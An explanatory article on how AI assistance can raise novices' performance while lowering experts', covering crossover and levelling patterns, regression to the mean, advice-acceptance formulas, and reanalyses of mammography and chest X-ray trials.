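# AI assistance that helps novices and harms experts: how to find it, report it and remedy it

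## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI assistants draft letters, write code, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and help steer cars. Their users differ considerably in how well they do the same work alone. An assistant that helps the weakest users may do nothing for the strongest, or may make them perform worse. If the gains and losses are about the same size, the average effect across all users in a trial will be close to zero.

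Something like this seems to have happened in breast screening. Fifty readers judged 180 mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers, and the trial found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They found that the 44 weaker readers did slightly better on the easier cancers with the software, while the six best readers' detection of the difficult ones dropped by 14.5 percentage points. Six readers is a small group, and the researchers drew the line between "best" and "weaker" after seeing the data. Even so, a hospital that saw only the average would have had no reason to check whether the software affected its best readers differently.

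The claim that an assistant helps novices and harms experts is easy to confuse with a milder and much more common finding, that experts gain less than novices. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### What to measure

*Assistance* means the advice, drafts, warnings or control actions that a system supplies while a person does a task. *Skill* means how well the person does that task without assistance. *Novice* and *expert* mean people with low and high skill on the task being tested, whatever their job titles. Years of experience and familiarity with the material are only indirect signs of skill. For example, a senior radiologist can be mediocre at spotting rib fractures.

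The *effect of assistance* is performance with assistance minus performance without it, signed so that a positive number is an improvement. (For minutes or errors, where less is better, the subtraction runs the other way.) Nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so a trial has to estimate the effect, either by having each person do comparable work in both conditions or by comparing people who have the assistant with similar people who don't. The *average effect* takes in everyone in the study, and the *effect by skill* is the average among people of a given skill level. With two groups, the connection is simple arithmetic:

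average effect = (share of novices × effect among novices) + (share of experts × effect among experts)

### Four patterns

The scores below are invented. Each table supposes a task marked out of 100 and equal numbers of novices and experts.

In **levelling**, novices gain more than experts, and experts do not lose.

| Levelling | Without | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 66 | +16 |
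| Experts | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Average | 65 | 75 | +10 |

In practice, AI assistance often helps both novices and experts but helps novices more. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the AI assistant raised the share of less educated participants who found the root cause of a business problem from 49.5% to 84.1%, and the share of more educated participants who did so from 64.7% to 88.1%. Education is only an indirect sign of skill, however. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same tendency for narrow programming tasks, but notes some writing experiments in which the effect on the quality of experts' work may have been negative.

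In a **crossover**, novices gain and experts lose.

| Crossover | Without | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Experts | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The zero in the bottom row depends on the mix of novices and experts in the sample. The same assistant would have an average effect of +6 if novices made up 80% of the sample, and −6 if they made up 20%. Two well-run trials of one product could therefore find opposite average effects because one recruited mostly trainees and the other mostly consultants.

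Education researchers have already studied a similar crossover, the expertise reversal effect, in which the better of two teaching methods for beginners can be the worse one for advanced learners. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in that literature also means narrow, task-specific knowledge. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, in which learners with little prior knowledge learned more from heavily supported teaching and learners with a lot learned more from lightly supported teaching. This makes a crossover with AI assistance less surprising, but it is weak evidence for one because those studies measured what people learned, while the effect of assistance is about how well they perform while they have the help.

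In the **reverse pattern**, experts gain more than novices, or novices lose.

| Reverse pattern | Without | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Experts | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The average is again zero, so a null average doesn't show who needs protecting. A field experiment in Kenya found a similar pattern. According to Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*, the researchers recruited 640 small-business owners and gave half of them a GPT-4 business adviser over WhatsApp and the other half standard training guides. The paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained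 over 15%, though the gain is less certain than the loss.

A **ceiling effect** is a limitation of the test. Experts cannot gain because they already score near the maximum.

| Ceiling effect | Without | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Experts | 97 | 99 | +2 |
| Average | 73.5 | 84.5 | +11 |

The experts could gain at most three points, and they gained two. An evaluator who sees only the effects column will miss this limit and call the result levelling. On a harder task the experts might have gained 25 points, and the true pattern would then be the reverse of levelling. A ceiling like this can shrink a gain to zero but can't turn it into a loss.

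Published terms do not always separate these patterns. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, distinguish a "levelling effect", in which AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, from a "multiplier effect", in which AI widens it. These terms suit their subject, which is what happens to jobs, but they miss a distinction that evaluators need. A crossover also narrows the gap, so a study in which the experts got worse would count as levelling.

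### What would refute a crossover

To establish a crossover, a trial must show an effect above zero among novices and below zero among experts. A smaller effect among experts than among novices is not enough, because the levelling and ceiling tables also show one.

Medical statisticians call a difference between a treatment's effects in different subgroups an *interaction*. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* separates quantitative interactions, where every subgroup benefits but by different amounts, from qualitative ones, where a treatment helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. *Quint*, which describes software for finding such subgroups, gives "disordinal" as another name for an interaction in which the effect changes direction. The usual statistical test assumes that the effect is the same in every subgroup. A significant result is evidence against that assumption,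 but it doesn't indicate whether the treatment harmed anyone.

Even if novices clearly gained, say, 12 points, the number to look for is the effect among experts, with its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data).

- If the experts' effect is +4, with an interval from +1 to +7, the crossover claim is refuted for those experts on that task. They gained.
- If it is +1, with an interval from −5 to +7, the question is open, even if the difference between novices and experts is highly significant.
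- If it is −6, with an interval from −10 to −2, the experts lost and the claim stands, provided that the comparison was sound.

A narrow interval around zero, say from −0.5 to +0.5, also rules out the claim for practical purposes, because any loss would be too small to matter. Small trials seldom produce an interval that narrow. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes two common tests for qualitative interactions as biased and not very powerful, so failing to detect a crossover is weak evidence that there isn't one.

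Crossover claims depend less on the choice of measure than levelling claims do. In the root-cause figures, the less educated group's success rate rose by 34.6 percentage points and the more educated group's by 23.4, which looks like strong levelling. But the assistant reduced failures by about 69% in one group and 66% in the other, which is hardly any levelling. If the more educated group's success rate had fallen, both measures would have shown it.

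A crossover also requires novices to gain, so a loss among experts is not enough to show one. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, and another in which programmers finished a small standard task 56% faster with an AI tool. Together, these results don't establish a crossover, because the tasks differed as well as the people, and Lobentanzer attributes the difference in results to the complexity of the tasks. Testing the claim requires novices and experts to do the same task with the same assistant.

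Harm to some individuals does not establish a crossover either. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that AI predictions improved the performance of some of its 140 radiologists and worsened that of others, but unaided skill did not reliably predict who would benefit and who would be harmed. The radiologists who were harmed were not, as a group, the experts, so the result was not a crossover.

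### Regression to the mean

The measured effect on experts can be clearly negative even when the assistance did not harm them. The most common cause is regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme score tend to score nearer the average next time, with or without assistance.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, explain regression to the mean with a midterm and a final exam. A student's mark depends partly on what the student knows and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. The students with the highest midterm marks are mostly able, but a disproportionate number were also lucky that day, and the luck does not carry over. On the final, their average falls towards the class average although none of them has become less able. The average of the students with the lowest midterm marks rises for the same reason.

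Invented exam scores show how luck alone can make an AI assistant appear to help novices and harm experts. Suppose the class average is 70 on both the midterm and the final. The ten students with the highest midterm scores average 95 on the midterm and 90 on the final, while the ten with the lowest go from 45 to 50. If the school had introduced an assistant that had no effect between the two exams, a before-and-after comparison would still show a 5-point gain for the weakest students and a 5-point loss for the strongest. A simulated assistant that does nothing produces the same pattern. One sign that luck is responsible is that the pattern also appears backwards in time. The ten best students on the final will, on average, have scored lower on the midterm, which they took before the assistant was introduced.

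This matters for one of the most striking results in the field. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared law exam performance with and without GPT-4 and found huge gains for students at the bottom of the class and declines for those at the top. *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (Duncan, 2023) reports a 45% improvement at the bottom and a 20% drop at the top, among 48 students who sat one exam unaided and then another with GPT-4. If the unaided exam was also used to rank the students, some of the improvement and some of the drop would have happened without AI. It is unclear whether luck could explain a drop as large as 20%. A comparison group that sat both exams unaided would show how much of each change to attribute to luck.

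Yu and colleagues showed how much this illusion can distort results. When they used the same X-rays to measure both a radiologist's unaided skill and the benefit from AI, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more, and the link was highly significant. But they could no longer distinguish the link from zero when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. The Kenyan experiment used a different safeguard, a randomly chosen comparison group. Struggling businesses would be expected to drift back towards the average equally with or without the adviser, so subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels the drift.

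### Why losses among experts bear on safety

A large gain among many novices may not justify a small loss among a few experts, because the two groups' work usually isn't interchangeable. Organisations tend to send their hardest cases to their best people, and the loss in the mammography data occurred on cancers that at least half of the readers had missed unaided.

Experts also check other people's work, and increasingly the work of AI systems. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that experts more often steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often pasted the output in or gave it a surface check. The sample is too small to settle much, but this division of labour is familiar, and it means that an expert may be the only person left to catch a mistake that a novice misses.

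Suppose novices get 200 of every 1,000 cases wrong and an expert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 40 get through. An assistant cuts the novices' errors to 150 but makes the reviewer less alert, so the reviewer catches only 70% of them. With four novices to each reviewer, the average person's success rate rises by 2 percentage points, but the number of errors that get through also rises, from 40 to 45.

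## Working out which users an assistant is likely to help or harm

An evaluator can roughly predict who will gain and who will lose before running a trial. For an assistant that gives advice, the prediction needs four numbers: how often the user is right alone, how often the AI is right, how often the user accepts correct advice, and how often the user accepts wrong advice. Assistants can also slow users down, burden experts with help they don't need, or draw attention away from whatever the system has not marked. These mechanisms leave different patterns in trial data, so a trial that records the right details can show which of them caused a loss.

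### Accepting right and wrong advice

Suppose a user answers a question, sees the AI's answer and decides whether to switch. Let

- *h* be the share of questions the user gets right alone,
- *a* be the share the AI gets right,
- *r1* be how often the user switches when the user is wrong and the AI is right,
- *r2* be how often the user switches when the user is right and the AI is wrong.

Advice changes the score only in the last two situations. If both are right there is nothing to change, and if both are wrong, switching replaces one wrong answer with another. When the user's errors and the AI's are independent, the AI is right and the user wrong on (1 − h)a of the questions, and the reverse holds on h(1 − a) of them. So

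effect of assistance = r1(1 − h)a − r2·h(1 − a)

The first term is the share of *aided decisions*, which are right only with assistance, and the second is the share of *hindered decisions*, which are right only without it. Povyakalo and colleagues used the same subtraction in their mammography analysis.

If the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often, at a rate r, the formula shrinks to r(a − h). Users who are less accurate than the AI gain, users who are more accurate lose, and the break-even point is h = a. Here is the calculation for an AI that is right 80% of the time and users who accept half of all advice they disagree with:

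| | Alone | Aided decisions | Hindered decisions | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 | 0.85 |

This is a crossover, meaning that the novice gains and the expert loses, even though both treat advice in exactly the same way. The expert loses because they have few wrong answers for the advice to correct and many right ones that they might abandon when the advice is wrong.

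An expert who is better at spotting wrong advice can avoid the loss. The expert does at least as well with the assistant as alone if r2/r1 is no more than (1 − h)a / [h(1 − a)], which is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. For example, an expert who accepts half of the right advice can accept up to about 22% of the wrong advice without losing accuracy. The limit gets stricter as skill rises: for someone who is right 95% of the time alone, it is 0.21. The novice could accept wrong advice more than twice as readily as right advice and still gain.

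Experts may not be good at judging which AI advice to accept. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI advisers, found that skill at answering did not predict skill at using the AI. Some strong teams rejected too much correct advice, some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice, and middling teams struck the best balance.

The pattern can also reverse, so that AI assistance harms novices and helps experts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT lowered scores on a maths task, mostly among participants with weak maths skills, who had trouble telling plausible wrong answers from right ones. The formula shows how this can happen. If an AI is right half the time, a novice who scores 40% alone, and accepts 40% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, falls to 36%. With the same AI, an expert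 who scores 80% alone, and accepts 50% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice, rises to 81%.

The formula also explains why encouraging people to accept more advice may not improve their performance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment with law school admission questions, in which the experimenters had made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Adding explanations to the AI's answers improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, with no observable improvement overall. The formula r(a − h) predicts this result, because increasing r has little effect when a and h are about equal.

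To detect this mechanism, an evaluator should split the results by whether the AI was right. If experts do worse because they accept wrong advice, their losses should fall on the cases where the AI was wrong. The overall score can't show this because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, the same gain can come from accepting right advice more often or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If users record an answer before they see the AI's, the evaluator can directly calculate the share of right advice they accept (r1) and the share of wrong advice they resist (1 − r2). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both.

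Two recent studies made this kind of split and found little harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 items that the AI got right. On 76 items that it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared assisted and unassisted reviewers of court cases that a defendant had not contested. Assisted reviewers followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but the gains from right recommendations were larger. Neither result shows how the most skilled participants fared. An evaluator would have to repeat the split for that group separately to find out.

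### When the AI and the user make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a convenient assumption and often a false one. A blurred scan is hard for the radiologist and for the software. Let *c* be the share of questions that both get wrong. The effect of assistance is then

r1(1 − h − c) − r2(1 − a − c)

If r1 and r2 are equal, c cancels out and the effect is still r(a − h). Shared mistakes matter when users are selective, and hurt selective experts most. In the next table, the AI is again 80% accurate and the expert 90% accurate, and the expert accepts 50% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice.

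| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the expert right | Effect, in points | Highest r2/r1 without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 8% | 18% | +0.4 | 0.44 |
| 6% | 4% | 14% | −0.8 | 0.29 |
| 10% (every expert error) | 0% | 10% | −2.0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the AI never corrects the expert, so nothing offsets the errors the expert makes by accepting its wrong advice. If the AI errs only on questions the novice would have got wrong anyway, its advice can't turn any of the novice's right answers into wrong ones.

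The mammography software nearly fits the bottom row. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that it tended to mark the cancers that readers were likely to find without it, and to miss most of those that readers also missed. An evaluator can check for this before the trial by running the AI on cases that experts have already judged unaided and counting how many of their errors it would have corrected. This count is needed even if the AI is highly accurate on its own.

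Shared evidence can also do damage when people blend the AI's judgement with their own instead of choosing between them. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) modelled a case as a pool of clues, some held only by the user, some only by the AI, and some by both. Users who treat the AI's opinion as fresh evidence count the shared clues twice. If they also give it full weight and already hold more than half of the AI's clues, a weak AI makes them less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same threshold of one half, below which even a weak AI helps.

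Because experts hold more of the clues, the model predicts that the AI will help novices and harm experts. Suppose a case has 100 equally useful clues, of which the expert has 80, the novice 20 and the AI a random 40. If the expert alone is right 90% of the time, the model implies that the novice alone is right 74% of the time and the AI 82%. When they use the AI's advice and count shared clues twice, the expert's accuracy falls from 90% to 89.8% and the novice's rises from 74% to 84%. Under these assumptions, no amount of overlap could make the expert's loss larger than about 1.4 points, so double counting alone is a poor explanation for a large loss among experts.

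It may also be rare. Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that crowd workers answered with help from one of two AIs. They estimated the overlap at 13% for one AI and 7% for the other, far below one half. The workers also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They were not experts, however, and the overlap was higher in maths than in physics or moral reasoning. The sign is that users give the AI's opinion the same weight whether or not it repeats what they already know. Kong and colleagues checked this by comparing how workers used two AIs with different amounts of overlap.

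### When the AI is better than the expert

Now suppose the AI is right 97% of the time and the expert is still right 90% of the time. With independent errors, the AI can correct the expert on 9.7% of questions and mislead the expert on 2.7%. An expert who accepts half of all advice rises from 90% to 93.5%, so the assistance helps and there is no crossover.

The expert's main mistake is now rejecting the AI's useful corrections, which lowers accuracy by 4.85 points. Accepting its misleading answers lowers accuracy by only 1.35 points. Accepting every answer would have given 97% accuracy. To do better than the AI alone, the expert must reject useful corrections less than 28% as often as misleading answers. For example, an expert who rejects half of the misleading answers must reject less than about 14% of the useful corrections.

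In ChatBench, GPT-4o alone was right on 88.4% of the questions, and workers who used it reached 85.1%. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they took its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues calculated that a rule that followed it in about 92% of disagreements would have raised the score to 87.7%. A similar rule for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, would have done 1.4 points worse than the workers' own judgement. Whether it helps to tell users to trust the AI more can therefore depend on the model. Radiologists may also give AI predictions too little weight.

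Inkpen and Michelucci (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar shortfall among novices, who improved with an AI's recommendations but remained less accurate than the AI. Deferring every time would close the gap, but *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that a policy of always deferring to the better party cannot outperform that party. Such a policy also leaves the AI's remaining errors unchecked.

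Evaluators should therefore also record how the AI scores alone. An expert who gains from assistance but still scores below the AI alone needs different help from an expert whom assistance has harmed. A control that makes advice easier to reject could worsen the first expert's performance. A crossover found with one model may also disappear with a more accurate one.

An AI with high average accuracy can still be less accurate than the expert on some types of case. Suppose the AI is right on 97% of routine cases but only 60% of rare ones, which make up a tenth of all cases, and the expert is right on 90% of both. If the expert accepts half of the AI's advice on each type, accuracy rises by 3.5 points on routine cases and falls by 15 on rare ones, but overall accuracy still rises by 1.65 points. The break-even calculation should therefore be done for each important type of case, especially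 the types that an organisation sends to its experts.

### Time

The same reasoning works for time, with the unaided time in place of unaided accuracy. Suppose that writing prompts takes 10 minutes, checking the output takes 20, and half of the outputs need a repair that takes 40. On average,

assisted time = 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 minutes

On average, the assistant saves 40 minutes for someone who needs 90 minutes alone and adds 10 minutes for someone who needs 40. The expert's time varies widely around that average. The task takes 30 minutes when the output is sound, which is 10 minutes less than working alone, and 70 minutes when the output needs repair, which is 30 minutes more.

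The weakest assumption in this example is that everyone has the same overheads. An expert who can check the output in 10 minutes and repair it in 20 would finish in 30 minutes on average and save 10. Assistance can save novices time while slowing experts only if skill shortens the unaided task more than it shortens the prompting, checking and repairing. That is plausible when the output is long and unfamiliar, but less so when an expert can see at a glance whether it is right.

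If overheads cause the experts' losses, novices' and experts' times should differ much less with assistance than without it. Activity logs should show experts spending the extra minutes on prompts, checks and repairs, and the worst losses should come on tasks where the output needed repair. Overheads could have caused the slowdown among experienced programmers in METR's trial, but the total times alone can't establish that. A trial should measure accuracy as well as time, because a user can cut the assisted time to 10 minutes by skipping the check and accepting every error.

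### Help that experts do not need

Entirely correct advice can still get in an expert's way. The best evidence comes from teaching research on the expertise reversal effect. In *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998) studied trainees learning from electrical wiring diagrams, some with built-in explanatory text and some without. They followed the same trainees as intensive training turned them from novices into more expert readers of such diagrams.

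Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, gives the results as effect sizes, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the diagrams with text had the better result.

| Test | As novices | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and troubleshooting | +1.67 | −0.44 |
| Fault-finding | +1.89 | −0.88 |

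The text that had greatly helped trainees now hindered them. They also rated the plain diagrams as easier to process once they knew enough to read them. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed results of this kind and named the effect.

The usual explanation is based on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A novice has no stored knowledge of how the circuit works, so the text supplies it. An expert already has that knowledge and uses up working memory matching the text against it, without learning anything new. The harm should be greatest when the expert can't avoid reading the extra material.

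An average can completely hide opposite effects on novices and experts. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) taught engineering students to analyse circuits and found no overall difference between teaching methods. According to Kalyuga's review, showing a worked example before each problem, instead of after it, had an effect size of +0.33 among students with little prior knowledge and −0.37 among those with more. The two groups were almost equal in size, so these effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

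Studies often find the reversal, but not always. In another experiment that Kalyuga reviews, the advantage of worked examples in a programming task shrank from 0.90 to 0.23 with training but never turned negative, which makes it a case of levelling. In a chemistry simulation, added pictures helped students with little knowledge and hindered those with more, but when the material was complex enough to be hard for everyone, the pictures helped both groups. Experts may therefore benefit from explanations on very hard tasks, even if similar explanations would hinder them on ordinary ones.

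The clearest evidence that an AI assistant harms experts through this mechanism would be that they do worse, take longer or report more effort even on cases where the AI was right, because accepting wrong advice would not cause that loss. The loss should also shrink if the assistant hides the same help until the expert asks for it.

### Attention

Some systems mark parts of a page or a scan without recommending an answer. The marks draw users' attention, and users may search the rest less carefully. They may also take the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is wrong.

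Alberdi and colleagues tested this with mammograms chosen to include many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the software's marks, and a separate, comparable group read the same mammograms without them. Readers without the marks found 54% of the cancers the software had left unmarked, and readers with them found 33%. Across all the cancers in the set, the figures were 73% without the marks and 61% with them. The set contained far more software failures than a clinic would see, so the overall drop is larger than the likely loss in ordinary screening. But the drop on unmarked cancers is good evidence that readers can miss a cancer because the software didn't mark it.

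This kind of harm should fall mainly on experts. When the assistant fails to mark a cancer, a strong reader can miss one they would otherwise have found, but the missing mark makes little difference to a weak reader who would have missed the cancer anyway.

A small proofreading experiment fits this prediction. CBS News reported that 33 undergraduates corrected a one-page business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker switched on. According to Government Technology, students with high verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, made an average of 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while students with lower scores made 12.3 and 17. Both groups did worse with the checker, so this was not a crossover, but the stronger students' lead shrank from 7.3 errors to 1. Each average comes from only a handful of students. Alberdi and colleagues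 cite the experiment as evidence that errors the software fails to mark harm skilled users more.

The pattern to look for is a gain on targets that the system marked and a loss on targets that it left unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues examined 5,839 of the readers' reports from the original mammography trial and found both effects, which roughly cancelled out. They also found that marks changed both whether readers examined a lesion and how suspicious it seemed to them. A trial therefore needs to record what users noticed before they decided. If experts never looked at the unmarked target, the remedy is to make them search before the marks appear. If they saw it and dismissed it, they treated the absence of a mark as advice, and the accuracy formula applies again.

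## What trials in medical imaging found

Among the medical imaging studies, the mammography trial came closest to showing a crossover, in which assistance helps novices and harms experts. The larger chest X-ray experiment found no reliable link between clinicians' skill and how much they benefited. Clinicians in both studies worked with and without assistance, and the results may differ partly because of how the analysts measured skill.

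### Computer prompts in breast screening

The organisers of the mammography trial hoped that the software's marks, or "prompts", would help less qualified readers send a larger share of cancers for further tests (their "sensitivity"), so that a radiographer could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each scan (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*).

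In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) report a study in which 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read 180 mammograms twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty showed cancers. Routine screening had caught 40 of these and missed the other 20, which experts could see in hindsight.

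The prompts did not significantly change sensitivity or the share of healthy women recalled. The radiographers, whom the software was meant to help, did not improve. The 95% interval for their sensitivity was 71% to 81% without prompts and 69% to 79% with them. The original team also compared more and less able readers and found no evidence that prompts affected them differently.

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the same readings using two scores, one for each reader's ability and one for each cancer's difficulty. Ability was based on readings without prompts, and was the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. Someone who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women scores 0.6, and someone who recalls women at random scores about 0. The 50 readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who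 missed it without prompts. Eighteen of the 60 cancers scored 0 because every reader found them.

The researchers then modelled the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, once with prompts and once without. They subtracted one model from the other to map where prompts helped and where they hurt. Based on the map, they divided readers at an ability of 0.65. They separated easier from difficult cancers at 0.5, where half the readers had missed them. They then sorted the raw results into these groups and reported the effect of prompts for two of the four combinations of reader and cancer.

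| | Sensitivity without prompts | Effect of prompts, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 (+0.3 to +2.8) |
| 44 weaker readers, 15 difficult cancers | 29.3% | – |
| 6 best readers, 45 easier cancers | 92.2% | – |
| 6 best readers, 15 difficult cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 (−25.7 to −3.4) |

The six best readers got 36 of 89 recorded decisions on difficult cancers right without prompts, and about 13 fewer with them. On the easier cancers, the other 44 readers got about 32 more decisions right with prompts, out of almost 2,000.

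These results don't contradict the original analysis. If nothing else changed, a loss of 14.5 points on a quarter of the cancers is a loss of only 3.6 points across all of them. A comparison of able and less able readers over the whole set could easily miss a loss that small.

However, a loss of sensitivity is not necessarily a loss of ability as the researchers defined it. Their ability score depends on how readers judge both cancers and healthy women, but they measured the effect of prompts on cancers alone. If prompts made the six readers more reluctant to recall anyone, they would have missed more cancers but also recalled fewer healthy women.

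The cause of the loss is also unclear. Readers may have trusted the absence of a mark, which would have harmed their accuracy most on the difficult cancers, because the software correctly marked only 4 of those 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. But Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect of the software either on the cancers it had marked correctly or on those it had not.

Two follow-up studies show how much the choice of cases matters. Taylor and colleagues built a second set of 120 mammograms to favour the software. Each cancer in the set had previously been missed by a reader, and the team favoured cancers that the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with prompts, just short of statistical significance. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases that put the software at a disadvantage in the study where readers with prompts found fewer cancers than a separate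 group without them. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers in that study. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, but 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, against 6 of the 19 without, so lower qualifications probably do not explain the worse result.

### Could luck explain the loss among the best readers?

Povyakalo and colleagues used the same unprompted readings to rank readers and as the baseline for the effect of prompts. This can cause regression to the mean, because some of the six best readers probably reached the top group partly through luck.

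The researchers reply that regression to the mean probably had little influence, because readers' ability and their unprompted sensitivity were not significantly correlated (p = 0.08). This defence is weak, since a p-value of 0.08 with 50 readers doesn't show that there was no correlation, and sensitivity is one of the two components of the ability score. The loss also occurred only on the difficult cancers, where the six readers had started 11 points ahead of the others.

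The unprompted counts allow a rough test of how much of the loss was luck. Without prompts, all 50 readers together recalled 229 of 748 difficult cancers, or 30.6%. If the six best readers had no real advantage on these cancers and the prompts did nothing, their sensitivity would fall from 40.4% to about 30.6% at the next reading. That drop of 9.8 points is two-thirds of the observed 14.5-point loss, and the remaining 4.7 points could easily be noise in a group this small. If half of the six readers' advantage was real, luck would explain only about 5 of the 14.5 points.

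Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the gain among the weaker readers, who made up 44 of the 50. Their sensitivity on the easier cancers was 89.8%, against 90.1% for all readers, so a return to the average would have raised it by only about 0.3 points, but it rose by 1.6. Regression could more easily explain the loss among the six best readers, because they are a small group from one extreme.

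Ranking the cancers by difficulty on the same readings has a smaller, opposite effect. Some cancers count as difficult partly because, by chance, more readers than expected missed them, and readers should find those slightly more often the next time. This would hide part of any real loss.

The interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points is also too narrow, because it treats the dividing lines as if they had been fixed in advance. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. It gives a good reason to test other skilled readers on difficult cancers, but not a reliable estimate of how much AI assistance would harm them.

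### A larger test with chest X-rays

Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists, who judged 15 possible findings on chest X-rays, such as a rib fracture or an enlarged heart. The AI supplied a probability for each finding. The reference answer was the average probability given by five chest specialists, and the main measure was how far the radiologist's estimate was from that average. A radiologist who says 30% when the specialists' average is 50% has an error of 20 points.

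The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.295 points worse to 1.440 points better. Without the AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were large enough to change a radiologist's rank among colleagues. Yu and colleagues had already shrunk each estimate towards the group average to reduce the effect of chance.

If a hospital could have identified the half of the radiologists who responded best to AI assistance, that half would have gained 0.472 points and the other half would have lost 0.357. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would respond best, even in combination. The radiologists predicted from these traits to gain less improved by 0.091 points, and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.070.

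The misleading link with measured skill, which appeared when the researchers used the same X-rays to measure skill and benefit, was a slope of 0.357 points of improvement for each extra point of unaided error. Luck can produce such a slope by itself. If the AI has no effect on anyone, then

naive slope = variance from luck ÷ (variance from luck + variance from real differences in skill)

For example, if luck accounts for 31% of the variance in measured error, a useless AI will appear to remove 0.31 points of error for each extra point a radiologist starts with. Yu and colleagues found a slope of 0.309 before correcting for noisy measurement.

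The researchers used split sampling, measuring the AI's effect on one X-ray at a time and the radiologist's skill on the others. The slope between the two was still positive but no longer statistically significant. A crossover would have required a clear slope, with the AI harming the best radiologists.

A newer analysis, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), suggests that more skilled radiologists gain a little less from AI. It used split sampling on all 227 radiologists in the dataset and scored each judgement as right or wrong. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.339 percentage points less, a borderline significant result (p = 0.052). Among radiologists with the same calibration, meaning the same gap between how confident they were and how often they were right, the difference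 grew to 0.685 points (p = 0.005).

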